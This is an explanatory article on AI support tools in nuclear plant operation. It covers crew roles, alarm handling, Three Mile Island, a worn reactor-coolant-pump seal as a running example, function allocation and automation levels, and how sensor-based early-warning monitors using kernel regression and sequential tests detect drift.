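# AI support systems in nuclear plant operation and their effects on operator control

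## How a nuclear plant is operated and where AI is used

AI support systems are software that helps staff run a nuclear plant. Some search technical documents. Others compare sensor readings with past operation, suggest what may be wrong with a machine, or carry out small operating tasks. Reactor operators have always worked with automatic controls, but the older ones follow rules that an engineer wrote and can check, while the behaviour of machine-learning software is derived from data. How this affects operators' control of the plant depends a good deal on what control they have now.

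Most of a nuclear plant is a steam plant. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure and on to steam generators. There it heats water in a second circuit to make the steam that turns the turbine. The operators keep power, pressure, temperature and water level within limits. They must also keep the fuel cool after the reactor has shut down, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat, at first about six or seven per cent of full power.

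### The crew

The *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to train its inspectors, sets out who does what on a shift. It describes a boiling-water plant, but the roles are much the same at other American reactors. The shift manager is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant and declares any emergency. Under the shift manager, a unit supervisor commands one reactor and gives the orders. Both hold a senior licence, which means the NRC has examined them and authorised them to direct others at the controls.

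Two licensed reactor operators work the panels. One, the "operator at the controls", watches the instruments and makes routine adjustments, and may not leave the area until a colleague has taken over. Some plants restrict this operator's phone and internet use. The second operator runs the tests and procedures that would distract the first. Non-licensed operators walk the plant, read local gauges and operate equipment outside the control room. A shift technical advisor, who knows reactor physics and thermodynamics, gives the crew an independent opinion when something goes wrong. The NRC's course slides, *Conduct of Operations*, list a minimum crew of seven for one reactor at power: two people with senior licences, two reactor operators, two floor operators, and the advisor, who must be within ten minutes of the control room.

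On a quiet shift, the crew holds a briefing, checks the control panels, logs readings and runs tests. Before the crew changes reactor power, the supervisor must approve the change. A second licensed operator then checks each action before it happens, and the crew uses only one method of changing power at a time. US regulations require a licensed operator's knowledge and consent before anyone operates a mechanism that may affect the chain reaction. Any software that takes over operating tasks must comply with that rule.

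### Alarms, procedures and the protection system

A control room has hundreds of alarm tiles. When a pressure or a flow passes its setpoint, a horn sounds and the tile for it flashes. For an alarm that nobody was expecting, the NRC manual prescribes an order of work:

1. Silence the horn and report the alarm to the unit supervisor, who repeats it back.
2. Take any immediate action that the condition demands.
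3. Check that no other alarm came in at the same moment.
4. Acknowledge the alarm.
5. Open the written response procedure for that tile, which gives the setpoint, the possible causes and the actions to take.

Following the response procedure, the operator compares redundant instruments to check whether the alarm is real. The crew carries out the procedure's actions even if the alarm clears by itself. If the problem goes beyond a single alarm, the supervisor moves the crew to an abnormal operating procedure, which covers a disturbance that has not become an emergency, and if it becomes one, to the emergency procedures.

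During a big disturbance, such as a reactor shutdown, alarms can arrive faster than the crew can work through them, so the crew suspends the formal response. Operators still acknowledge every alarm tile but announce only those that point to failing safety equipment or worsening plant conditions. They have to pick these out under pressure, relying on memory and training. Repeating alarms are another problem because people tend to assume that the next horn is the same nuisance alarm as the last one, and the manual warns operators to check. An AI tool that raises many false warnings would add to this problem.

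The protection system works without any of these people. Its own instrument channels compare quantities such as neutron level, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. When enough channels, commonly two out of three or four, show that a limit has been passed, the system shuts the reactor down. In a pressurised water reactor, breakers cut the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core within a few seconds, stopping the chain reaction. Related circuits start the emergency cooling pumps. The crew can shut the reactor down by hand sooner, and the NRC expects it to do so when conditions look wrong. The protection system does not diagnose the problem, so the operators still have to work out what happened and what to do next.

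### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania lost their water supply. Pressure in the reactor circuit rose, a relief valve opened, and within seconds the protection system shut down the reactor as designed. The relief valve then failed to close, and the reactor began losing the water that cooled the fuel. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that sets the pressure of the whole circuit.

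The operators did not see this. A light on the panel had gone out, which they took to mean that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The water level in the pressurizer was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water into it. The crew had been trained to avoid overfilling the circuit, so they cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Over two hours passed before someone closed a second valve in the same line and stopped the loss of water, and about half the core melted.

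During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, falling pressure and a hot discharge pipe both indicated that a relief valve was open. The crew discounted these signs because they had an explanation that fitted the valve's indicator light and the water level. Supporters of AI diagnosis can fairly argue that software analysing all the readings together might have flagged the conflict. It is equally fair to reply that software that treated the signal to close the valve as proof that it had closed would have reinforced the operators' mistake.

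The NRC manual lists the changes that followed the accident: redesigned panels, training based on an analysis of each task, and emergency procedures that start from symptoms, so that a crew can act on falling pressure before it knows the cause. The shift technical advisor role dates from the same reforms, which the NRC's *Task I.A.1* describes as an effort to get enough qualified people on every shift. The manual also cites an analysis that attributed three in four significant events at nuclear plants from 1995 to 1999 to human error, which is one reason managers keep looking for more help. The figure is old, and it doesn't account for the times a person noticed a fault and corrected it.

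### A pump seal that slowly wears

Most problems that operators deal with are slower and less dramatic than the Three Mile Island accident. One example is trouble with the shaft seal of a reactor coolant pump, one of the large pumps that push water through the core. The pump's motor is outside the water circuit and its impeller is inside, so the shaft passes through the pump casing. The seal keeps water at 150 atmospheres from escaping along the shaft.

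In the design that the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* describes, three seals in a row do this. The No. 1 seal does most of the sealing. Water pressure holds its two faces a fixed, very small distance apart, and a controlled trickle runs through the gap. To keep hot radioactive water away from the seal, the plant injects cool clean water into the pump at about 8 gallons (30 litres) a minute. About 5 gallons flow down into the reactor circuit. The other 3 flow up past a bearing and through the No. 1 seal, cooling both, and nearly all of that water returns to the pumps that supplied it. Operators call this return flow the leak-off.

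Suppose the gap widens with wear. Leak-off rises, and as long as injection stays at 8 gallons a minute, each extra gallon going up is a gallon less going down:

downward flow = 8 − upward flow

When 3 gallons flow up, 5 flow down, and when 6 flow up, only 2 flow down. If the upward flow exceeds 8 gallons, hot water from the reactor circuit starts to rise towards the bearing and the seal. A heat exchanger in the pump cools this water, but the temperature readings near the seal still start to increase. With this kind of wear, the flow reading therefore changes before the temperature readings do. Too little leak-off is also a fault, because the bearing and the seal then get less cooling.

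A changed leak-off reading can have causes other than wear. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, has studied abnormally high and low leak-off and relates it to start-up and shutdown, to water temperature, pressure and chemistry, and to ordinary wear of the seal faces. A drifting flow meter would also produce the same reading.

Without AI, a crew deals with the seal roughly as follows. Operators log the leak-off, and an engineer may follow the trend from week to week. If the flow passes its setpoint, an alarm sounds and a reactor operator opens the response procedure, compares the pump with the other pumps, and checks injection flow and temperatures. The supervisor may then enter the abnormal procedure for the pump. Working out which of the three seals is at fault takes some skill. In a practice question for the operators' licence examination,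 *Q86 — RCP Seal Failure / Standpipe Level*, the wrong answers include signs of other conditions that a candidate could mistake for a leak in the No. 2 seal. If the readings stay within limits, the crew can keep the pump running, watch it more closely and plan a repair. If the readings pass the limits, the crew at a typical plant follows the procedure to shut down the reactor, stop the pump and close the leak-off line.

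Stopping a plant too early over a leaking pump seal is expensive, but waiting too long can be dangerous. The NRC's *Issue 23* dates from 1980, when pump seals were failing often enough, and leaking badly enough, to strain the emergency pumps' capacity to replace the lost water. Stopping can mean a forced outage like the one at Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee in March 1996 to replace a leaking seal package, which the NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-58* (1996) describes.

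For example, the leak-off from one of four pumps might rise slowly from 3.0 to 3.6 gallons a minute over six weeks, while temperatures stay flat and no alarm sounds. Several crews would run the plant in that time, and each would see a normal reading. AI support ought to be useful in a case like this, but it could also mislead people.

### Kinds of support and kinds of software

There is no settled term for such support. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the British safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists "augmented intelligence and decision intelligence systems" together. It describes them as systems that support operators' decisions or take control of simple operational tasks to reduce the workload. It classes both as "expert systems", a term it also uses for the older kind of AI made of hand-written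 rules. Vendors prefer "assistant" and "copilot".

One can distinguish the two terms by what each leaves for the person to do. Augmented intelligence is AI that informs or advises someone who still makes the decision. For the pump, it might display that leak-off is higher than it should be at the present power and water temperature. Decision intelligence is AI that ranks or recommends courses of action and, in some uses, carries out simple ones. It might rank stopping the pump at the weekend above continuing to watch it, or trim the injection flow by itself. The distinction is not sharp, because a tired crew can treat a display as an order and a supervisor can ignore a ranking.

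The software differs too. Machine learning on sensor data uses numbers as both input and output. Engineers train a model on a long record of readings from healthy equipment until it can estimate one reading from the others. A gap between the estimate and the instrument's actual reading is a reason to investigate. A large language model also uses machine learning, but it is trained on text and answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the words it received.

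Sensor models and language models fail in different ways. A sensor model can miss a fault or raise a false warning. Adelard expects surprises mainly on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those that arise when another component has failed, which is when a crew most wants help. A language model can produce a fluent sentence that gives the wrong leak-off limit. Adelard thinks developers cannot in general eliminate such "hallucinations", so the system around the model has to catch them. An operator can often check a doubtful flow reading against another gauge in seconds, but has to find the source document to check a doubtful paragraph.

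Unlike either kind of model, the protection system has limits that engineers can write down and test. Adelard observes that anyone who could specify the right output for every possible input could probably build the function without AI.

### What plants use in late 2026

Document assistants are spreading fastest. In November 2024 the Californian company Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its search tool, Neutron Enterprise, at the Diablo Canyon plant. The software converts scanned pages to text, finds passages relevant to a question and uses a language model to answer from them. The aim is to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. A Diablo Canyon manager estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching records and procedures, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial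 intelligence is being used* (2025). That is the working time of seven or eight people. The manager called the tool a "copilot" and said explicitly that it was not a "decision-maker".

Atomic Canyon followed this in August 2026 with NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the whole American fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* reports that three industry bodies, including EPRI, helped develop and validate it, and that it draws on proprietary operating records as well as public NRC documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts, one that uses regulations, standards and technical reports to answer questions and another that finds accounts of similar events at other plants. Pilots ran for six months, with Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, among the first users. A competitor,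 Nuclearn, sells tools that speed up regulatory paperwork and find out how a plant solved a problem in the past.

*IEEE Spectrum*, the engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 American reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations during the year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length, including Nuclearn's count of more than 65 American partners. That figure counts partners rather than reactors, and includes NuScale, a company still developing its small reactors. The *Spectrum* article says the NIVA and Nuclearn language models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

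That is true of the controls, but less obviously true of decisions. When an engineer asks NIVA about worn pump seals, reads the past cases it selects and then advises the shift manager, the software influences what the crew does. Under the definition above, this is already augmented intelligence. The troubleshooting assistant that Atomic Canyon is developing would be even more closely involved in the crew's decisions.

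Other tools in use analyze equipment data. Early-warning systems have monitored sensor readings at some plants for years. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes AI helping specialists review component inspections during a maintenance outage, when the reactor is off.

Several better-publicised projects are not yet part of plant operation. Atomic Canyon was aiming to start a pilot of the troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Nuclearn and the simulator firm GSE Solutions are building AI into operator training simulators (Halldale, *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*). Using AI to control a reactor automatically is still experimental. Engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, reportedly a first in the United States (Patel, 2026, *Purdue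 Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). Microsoft and the US Department of Energy have a $60 million partnership that includes work on automating reactor control (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).

*Atoms for Algorithms* describes a government scientist's talk that included a slide on future AI-controlled plants, with an estimate of less than five per cent "human intervention during normal operations". It also quotes a critic who found the claims dangerous. In 2025, Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told reporters there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was predicting that AI would not make operating decisions in either the short or long term, because of the regulation and risk involved.

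## Deciding which tasks to give to AI

Before a plant installs an AI tool, someone has to decide which tasks to give the tool and which to leave to people. Engineers call this function allocation. Plants can easily skip this step because a vendor's product arrives with its tasks already chosen, and the plant then has to work out what is left for its operators. The nuclear industry has had a procedure that starts from the tasks instead for more than forty years.

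### The procedure

Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, wrote the procedure for the NRC. In outline, a design team works as follows:

1. List the plant's functions, such as keeping the pump seals cool, without assuming who or what will perform them. Split any function that is too large to deal with.
2. Ask whether automation is mandatory. It is if the conditions would harm a person, if the task is too fast or too precise for one, or if the law or the plant's safety policy requires it.
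3. If automation is mandatory, ask whether it is achievable at a reasonable cost, in time, and with enough reliability. If it isn't, redesign the function.
4. Ask whether human control is mandatory, for instance because of a regulation or a labour agreement, or because the decision is whether the plant should run at all. Check that a person can actually do the task.
5. Divide the rest according to who performs more reliably. Where some steps suit a machine and others a person, split the function between them.
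6. Give some tasks back to people if the operators would otherwise lose track of the plant.
7. Describe the job that remains for the operators, and test it.

In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the NRC reduce the first step in allocating a function to two questions, whether all of it must be automatic and whether all of it can be. They observe that the answer is rarely yes to both, so people and machines share most tasks.

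Operators work from a mental picture of the plant that they keep current by doing tasks, so automating a task also takes away what they would have learned from it. Pulliam and colleagues therefore have the team return to operators some tasks that a machine could do equally well, provided the tasks are neither trivial nor demeaning. Without this step, operators are left with whatever the engineers could not automate, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation".

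The team makes its first allocation in a few minutes per function and then tests it much more strictly. It tests each function alone and then all of them together, because tasks that are reasonable one by one can add up to an impossible job. Most AI tools will go into existing control rooms, where three tests apply: whether the operator can sense, decide and act as fast as the function requires, whether a real person can do so despite fatigue and other things to attend to, and whether the operator will have enough information to know the plant's state at all times.

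The procedure's weak point is that its answers come from expert judgement. Pulliam and colleagues concede that no reliable tool exists for measuring how people will perform in a system that hasn't been built. Adding AI makes this worse, since a trained model's behaviour is also hard to predict. Still, the procedure requires the team to record its reasons, so a later team can find out which were wrong.

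### Fitts's list

One way to divide tasks is by whether people or machines perform them better. The psychologist Paul Fitts published the classic list of their respective strengths in 1951. It lists machines as better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. It also lists six human strengths, but AI has since reduced people's advantage in several of them.

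| People are better at (Fitts, 1951) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Overtaken wherever a suitable sensor exists. A floor operator may still notice a smell or a rattle that no sensor covers. |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Largely overtaken, for patterns that resemble the training data. |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Overtaken in volume and speed. A language model can still misstate what it retrieves. |
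| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a rule | Partly overtaken. Machine learning is induction on a large scale, but it is least dependable in conditions that the data barely cover. |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Contested. AI agents can revise a plan as they go, but nuclear plants have almost no experience of relying on this in a disturbance. |
| Exercising judgement | Contested, and the entry that most researchers still reserve for people. |

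The machine side of Fitts's list is also out of date. Fitts had in mind a machine that does the same thing every time. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so it doesn't necessarily have the advantage in routine work that the list gives to machines.

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that dividing tasks into those for people and those for machines may no longer have a role in allocation, because more and more tasks suit either. They nevertheless found that this division influenced the later literature, and nearly every paper on keeping people involved leaves decisions to the human. The usual reason is that machines lack judgement. Most of those papers are older than today's language models, so their agreement is weak evidence of what AI can do now. There are better reasons for keeping a decision with the operator, which hold even if the machine decides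 at least as well. Someone has to answer for the decision, and an operator who has stopped making decisions may be unable to start again in an emergency.

### Four stages and four levels

"Monitoring the pump seal" sounds like one task, but software might do most of it or hardly any. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages:

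- acquiring information, such as reading the leak-off flow
- analysing it, such as comparing the flow with what it ought to be
- deciding what to do
- acting, such as moving a valve or stopping a pump

Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A plant can automate the first two stages almost completely without automating the others. The model is useful mainly because it makes designers consider how the level of automation at each stage affects the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill.

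The NRC's review guidance describes three levels between manual and automatic operation: shared operation, operation by consent and operation by exception. Under consent, the machine acts only after a person approves, while under exception it acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters on a busy shift because, if the operator is looking elsewhere, the machine will still act under exception but not under consent.

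Adelard proposes a simpler scale specifically for AI, with four levels of autonomy. At the information level, the AI retrieves or displays something and the operator interprets it. At the advice level, it suggests an action or points out an anomaly, and a person must accept any action before it happens. At the limited control level, it makes simple decisions by itself, such as moving one actuator or changing one setting up to a fixed limit, and an operator can veto them. At the full autonomy level, it plans sequences of actions across several systems, probably with little oversight.

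Each level has its own difficulties. Information can be wrong or incomplete, and operators will find a missing fact much harder to spot than a false one. With advice, the operator has to judge the reasons as well as the facts. Adelard worries that operators will rely on the system too much or too little. For example, an operator who sees it make a mistake on an easy case may ignore it on a hard one. Limited control is in one respect easier to assess than advice, because engineers can list the ways a single valve can be in the wrong position. But the system can still behave erratically, for example by overreacting to sensor noise and repeatedly moving the valve back and forth. With full autonomy, nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions, so a monitor can only react once the plant is already in a bad state. Adelard recommends developing and trying out assurance methods for the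 levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

These scales are more useful for describing a design than for predicting how people will behave with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in process control, agree with critics that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that predictions differ from real-life observations frustratingly often. A team should use the stages to check that it has considered everything, then test the design with operators.

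### What the research since 1983 offers

Dickerson and colleagues wanted to know whether anything better had appeared since the NRC's 1983 reports, one of which is still the main technical basis for its guidance on allocation. They searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. Screening by title left 2,088, and screening by abstract left 638. The final set had 123, including 44 papers found through other papers' reference lists.

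About 39 per cent of these described qualitative methods, which sort possible allocations by descriptive criteria and expert opinion. Another 27 per cent mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, 24 per cent were quantitative, and the rest fitted none of these categories. The methods did not become meaningfully more quantitative over time, so a plant that allocates tasks by panel discussion in 2026 is not ignoring an established formula.

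To keep the work manageable, the reviewers did not screen the results of any keyword that returned more than 1,000 hits, which excluded searches on broad topics such as "function allocation" and "levels of automation". Following up reference lists should have recovered the best-known papers, but the percentages are less accurate for the field as a whole than for this sample. The reviewers also left out research on driving because they considered it too different from running a nuclear plant.

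The papers agree surprisingly closely on keeping people involved. Of the 123, 111 discuss it, and most recommend a moderate level of automation, around consent or exception, and warn against automating everything that can be automated. All 111 prefer an allocation that changes with the situation to a fixed one. This agreement calls for some caution because many of the papers come from researchers who design systems with changeable allocation, and the number of papers is little indication of how good their experiments were.

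### Automation that changes with the situation

Adaptive automation adjusts the machine's share of the work as the work proceeds. The machine takes on more tasks if the operator is overloaded and hands tasks back if the operator has too little to do, which also gives the operator practice in manual control. In one experiment in the review, a person and a robot assembled a device together. When the person slowed down or made too many errors, the robot took on more of the tasks until the person's performance recovered.

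Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a broken tube in a steam generator. The protection system will probably shut the reactor down by itself. The operators then follow a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator by stopping its feedwater, closing its steam valve and directing water to the others. Software could take over these steps while the operator deals with harder decisions. This is attractive because the steps are numerous and come in quick succession, but the operator would have to find out what the software had already done at a time when a mistake about a valve's position could be serious.

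*Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, lists the possible triggers for shifting tasks between the operator and the automation: an operator's command, the operator's physical or mental state, a drop in the operator's performance, a change in the plant, a particular event, or a combination of these. Most of the papers in the Dickerson review favor letting the operator decide when to switch. This avoids surprises but gives an overloaded operator one more thing to do.

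Higgins and colleagues went through the NRC's guidance line by line to see whether a reviewer could use it to judge an adaptive system. They found it adequate for checking whether operators can monitor the automation and detect its failure, but inadequate for much of what makes such a system adaptive. The guidance on allocation assumes that the operator's role stays the same, and its diagram shows only fixed levels of automation. The guidance also doesn't help a reviewer decide how many different arrangements an operator can keep track of, which kind of trigger suits which task, or where to set the threshold. If performance hovers around the threshold, control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

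Dickerson and colleagues identify another gap in existing methods, which don't allocate functions among people, AI, powered safety equipment and natural physical effects all at once. New reactor designs rely more on these effects, such as water that circulates without pumps. The NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, makes the gap more pressing.

Until there is better guidance, the prudent course is probably to use a few preset ways of dividing tasks between operators and AI, always display the current one, and change it only on an operator's command. In the United States, a trigger that gave software control over the chain reaction without asking the operator would also be hard to reconcile with the rule that a licensed operator must know and consent.

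### Where the AI sits

The same software can be harmless in one part of a plant and unacceptable in another. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, starts from the control loop, which consists of all the human and automatic functions that directly change the state of the plant in real time. AI could be placed outside the loop or in any of four places inside it.

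The innermost place for AI is basic process control, such as keeping the water in a tank at the right level. Bye cites a chemical plant where a machine-learning agent could do this when a conventional controller could not. Such an agent might be acceptable in a nuclear plant if engineers confined it to a few inputs and outputs, tested it for exactly that use, and backed it up with safety equipment.

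The protection system is that safety equipment, so no other system backs it up in the same way. Engineers make it dependable with diverse designs, analogue backups and mathematical proof, and the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in it. Bye does not think this part of the plant is ready for AI. A possible exception is AI that runs alongside a conventional system, with the safety claim based entirely on the conventional one.

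AI can also advise the crew by filtering alarms during a disturbance, proposing a diagnosis or guiding operators through a procedure. The software's accuracy is only part of the problem, because operators may trust the system when it is wrong or distrust it when it is right. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", a fair question for anyone who proposes to make an AI tool safe by having a person oversee it.

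AI could bypass the control room and run the plant directly, perhaps with a way for operators to interrupt it. Whether that is tolerable depends on the worst possible outcome. Bye can imagine it for a reactor in a very remote place or on the moon, but expects that ordinary plants will still need human oversight.

Maintenance planning, design, and searching reports of past events are off-line work, outside the control loop. The users are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before anyone acts on it, and regulation is lighter. Errors can still get through, and a bad maintenance decision can leave a hidden fault that operators discover months later, when they need the equipment.

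The demands differ because the consequences, the time available and the user all differ. An engineer searching old reports can make good use of a tool that is right 94 per cent of the time, but for process control Bye has in mind failure rates of around one in a million. The kind of AI also matters, since engineers can check that a sensor model gives the same output for the same input, while a language model may invent something.

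A plant can easily move a tool from off-line to on-line use without noticing. If it connects its search tool for past events to a display that advises operators during a disturbance, the tool becomes part of the control loop, even though its code hasn't changed. Atomic Canyon's planned troubleshooting assistant could move into on-line use in this way, depending on who uses it and when. A plant should therefore reconsider which tasks it gives a tool whenever the tool gets a new user, as well as when it gets a new version.

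### The pump seal, stage by stage

The slowly wearing pump seal, with leak-off up from 3.0 to 3.6 gallons a minute in six weeks and no alarm, illustrates these choices. Two of the procedure's questions have clear answers, and the rest are open. Sensing must be automatic, because nobody can stand beside the pump for weeks while the reactor runs. Stopping the pump must remain under human control, because it means shutting down the reactor.

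Acquiring information should be fully automatic. The sensors already exist, and software that keeps every reading from all four pumps preserves the trend when the crews change. But an operator who no longer logs the leak-off may stop thinking about it. Copying out numbers that a computer has already stored is the sort of trivial task to avoid, so it would be better to have the operator compare the four pumps once a shift and record whether they look alike.

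Analysis should be highly automated too. A model can flag a persistent gap between actual and expected leak-off. AI can help most here, because no single crew sees the whole rise in leak-off. But a drifting flow meter would produce the same gap, and the crew would learn to ignore the flags if false ones were frequent. An operator could also take a blank screen to mean that the pump is healthy when the fault is of a kind new to the model. The display should therefore show the gap next to the raw readings from all four pumps, without naming a cause. Under Adelard's scheme, this already counts as advice, because the software draws attention to an anomaly.

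People should decide whether to watch the pump more closely, plan a repair, or shut down now. Software could rank these options by searching the histories of hundreds of similar pumps, and the ranking might help counter a manager's reluctance to stop generating electricity. But it would depend on a forecast. If the upward flow kept rising by 0.1 gallons a week, it would take another 44 weeks to reach the 8 gallons of injected water, and it would reach the plant's own limit well before that. However, wear may not be steady, and a crew in the middle of a shift would struggle to check the forecast. Deciding quickly gains little with a fault this slow. It would be better for engineers to use the ranking off-line, where they have days to question it, and bring their own recommendation to the shift manager.

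For action, the case for AI is poor. Stopping the pump stays manual, under the written procedure. The one candidate for automation is the injection flow. If 3.6 gallons go up, only 4.4 of the 8 go down into the reactor circuit, and raising injection to 8.6 would restore the original 5:

8.6 − 3.6 = 5.0

An automatic adjustment would keep hot water away from the seal and save the operator a small task. It would also make the seal's continuing wear harder to notice, because the downward flow would stay at its usual value. Operation by consent avoids this problem because the operator must approve each change and so learns that the pump needs more water than it used to. An ordinary controller can hold the flow at the approved value, so this task doesn't need AI.

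The operator still has to compare the pumps, check a flagged gap against other instruments, tell the supervisor, and approve or carry out any change. That is a reasonable job for one pump, but the plant will want the same software on its other pumps, its valves and its turbine. An operator who can look into one flag carefully may not manage twenty in a shift, so the team has to test the combined load before it approves the software for a second machine. The team could also set a simple adaptive rule that, after a reactor shutdown, the software holds back flags about slow wear until the crew asks for them.

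## Detecting early signs of trouble in sensor data

A person or program needs to know what the leak-off flow should be to recognize that 3.6 gallons a minute is too high. A conventional alarm uses one fixed setpoint. To avoid false alarms, engineers have to set it above any flow that a healthy pump produces at any reactor power and water temperature. Suppose the setpoint for the example pump is 5 gallons a minute, an invented but plausible figure. If leak-off starts at 3.0 gallons a minute and rises by 0.1 gallons a minute each week, the alarm will sound after 20 weeks.

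An early-warning monitor uses the plant's other readings to estimate what the flow should be at this moment. A leak-off flow of 3.2 might be normal when the injected water is warm and suspicious when it is cool, and unlike a fixed setpoint, the monitor can distinguish the two cases. But a fixed setpoint depends only on one instrument and one number that anybody can look up, while the monitor also depends on other instruments, old data and a model, any of which can be wrong. It therefore makes sense to use the monitor in addition to the alarms, not as a replacement.

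### How engineers build a monitor

Researchers at the University of Tennessee set out the method in the NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008), which they wrote to help the agency's staff judge such systems. In outline, engineers work as follows:

1. Choose a group of related signals, usually between 3 and 30. Each should rise and fall with at least one other.
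2. Collect readings from a period when the equipment was healthy, and remove errors. Use one part of the data to build the model, another to tune it and a third to measure how well it works.
3. Build a model that estimates what each reading should be.
4. Subtract the estimate from the actual reading. The difference is the residual.
5. Test whether a run of residuals differs from zero by more than noise would explain.
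6. Send the warning to somebody who can investigate it, and record what that person finds.

One of the models in the NRC review covered nine sensors that measure feedwater flow, steam flow, turbine pressure and steam pressure. The researchers built it from 30,000 sets of readings from March to June 2001, tuned it on data from July and early August, and tested it on data up to mid-October. All the readings came from operation at high power. A plant that put this model into service would enter its first January with no stored readings from that month.

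### Kernel regression

The review's model uses auto-associative kernel regression. "Auto-associative" means that the model's inputs and outputs are the same signals. It takes the actual readings and returns the values they should have. The model stores examples of healthy plant states (500 in the review) instead of learning a formula, and compares each new set of readings with all of them in three calculations.

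The model first computes the distance *d* between the new readings and each stored state, by squaring the difference in each signal, adding the squares and taking the root. Engineers rescale the signals beforehand so that a degree and a gallon count comparably. The model then gives each stored state a weight, which is close to 1 for a near-identical state and close to 0 for a distant one:

weight = exp(−d² / 2h²)

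The estimate for each signal is the weighted average of its stored values:

estimate = sum of (weight × stored value) / sum of weights

The bandwidth *h* determines how close a stored state must be to count. If *h* is very small, the estimate jumps from one stored state to the next. If it is very large, every state counts about equally and the estimate stays close to the overall average. Engineers try several values and keep the one that gives the smallest error on the tuning data.

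This example uses invented numbers for a monitor with only three signals and three stored states. A difference of 5 °C or of 0.2 gallons a minute counts as one unit of distance, and *h* is 1. The injected water is now at 45 °C, leak-off from pump A is 3.6 gallons a minute, and leak-off from pump B is 3.1.

| Stored state | Water temperature | Pump A leak-off | Pump B leak-off | d² from current readings | Weight |
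|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 °C | 2.8 | 2.9 | 18 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 45 °C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 9 | 0.0111 |
| 3 | 50 °C | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6 | 0.0498 |

The weighted average for pump A is 3.16, so the residual is 3.6 − 3.16 = 0.44. This is clearly abnormal, but it understates the true excess of 0.6, since pump A leaked 3.0 in the only stored state with water at 45 °C. The model matched the current readings mainly to state 3 because the comparison includes pump A's high reading, which pulls the match towards states with high leak-off.

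The NRC review calls this effect auto-sensitivity and measures it as the share of a fault that appears in the estimate. Here it is 0.16 / 0.6, or about 0.27. At a value of 1, the estimate would follow the fault exactly and the monitor would never detect it. In the review's own models, which were built with clean data, auto-sensitivity ranged from 0.08 to 0.71 depending on the sensor. The smallest drift that a monitor can reliably detect is the uncertainty of its estimate divided by (1 − auto-sensitivity). A model with an uncertainty of 1 per cent and an auto-sensitivity of 0.2 can therefore reliably detect a drift of 1.25 per cent or more.

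The fault also affects the estimate for the healthy pump. The model estimates pump B's leak flow at 3.26, so the actual flow of 3.1 looks too low. Anyone who sees only a list of flagged signals could send a technician to the wrong pump. Engineers can correct the estimate for pump A by leaving its own reading out of the comparison. In the example, the estimate for A then becomes exactly 3.0 and the residual 0.6. This method requires a separate model for every signal, and each model has less information to use. It also does not help pump B, because B's estimate still depends on pump A's abnormal reading. Without B's own reading, the estimate is about 3.28, so B's flow still looks too low. An engineer who compares the residuals, 0.6 for A and about 0.18 for B, would at least check the right pump first.

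### Testing the residual

Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy. A monitor could raise a warning whenever one residual is large, but a single noisy reading would then be enough. The sequential probability ratio test instead accumulates evidence over many readings. It compares two explanations, that the residuals vary around zero or that they vary around some shift *M*. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each new residual *r* changes a running total by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which simplifies to:

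increment = (M/σ²)(r − M/2)

Residuals above half the shift push the total up and smaller ones push it down. The test stops when the total reaches either of two thresholds, which depend on the false-alarm probability α and the miss probability β that the engineers will accept:

warn at ln((1 − β)/α)

declare healthy at ln(β/(1 − α))

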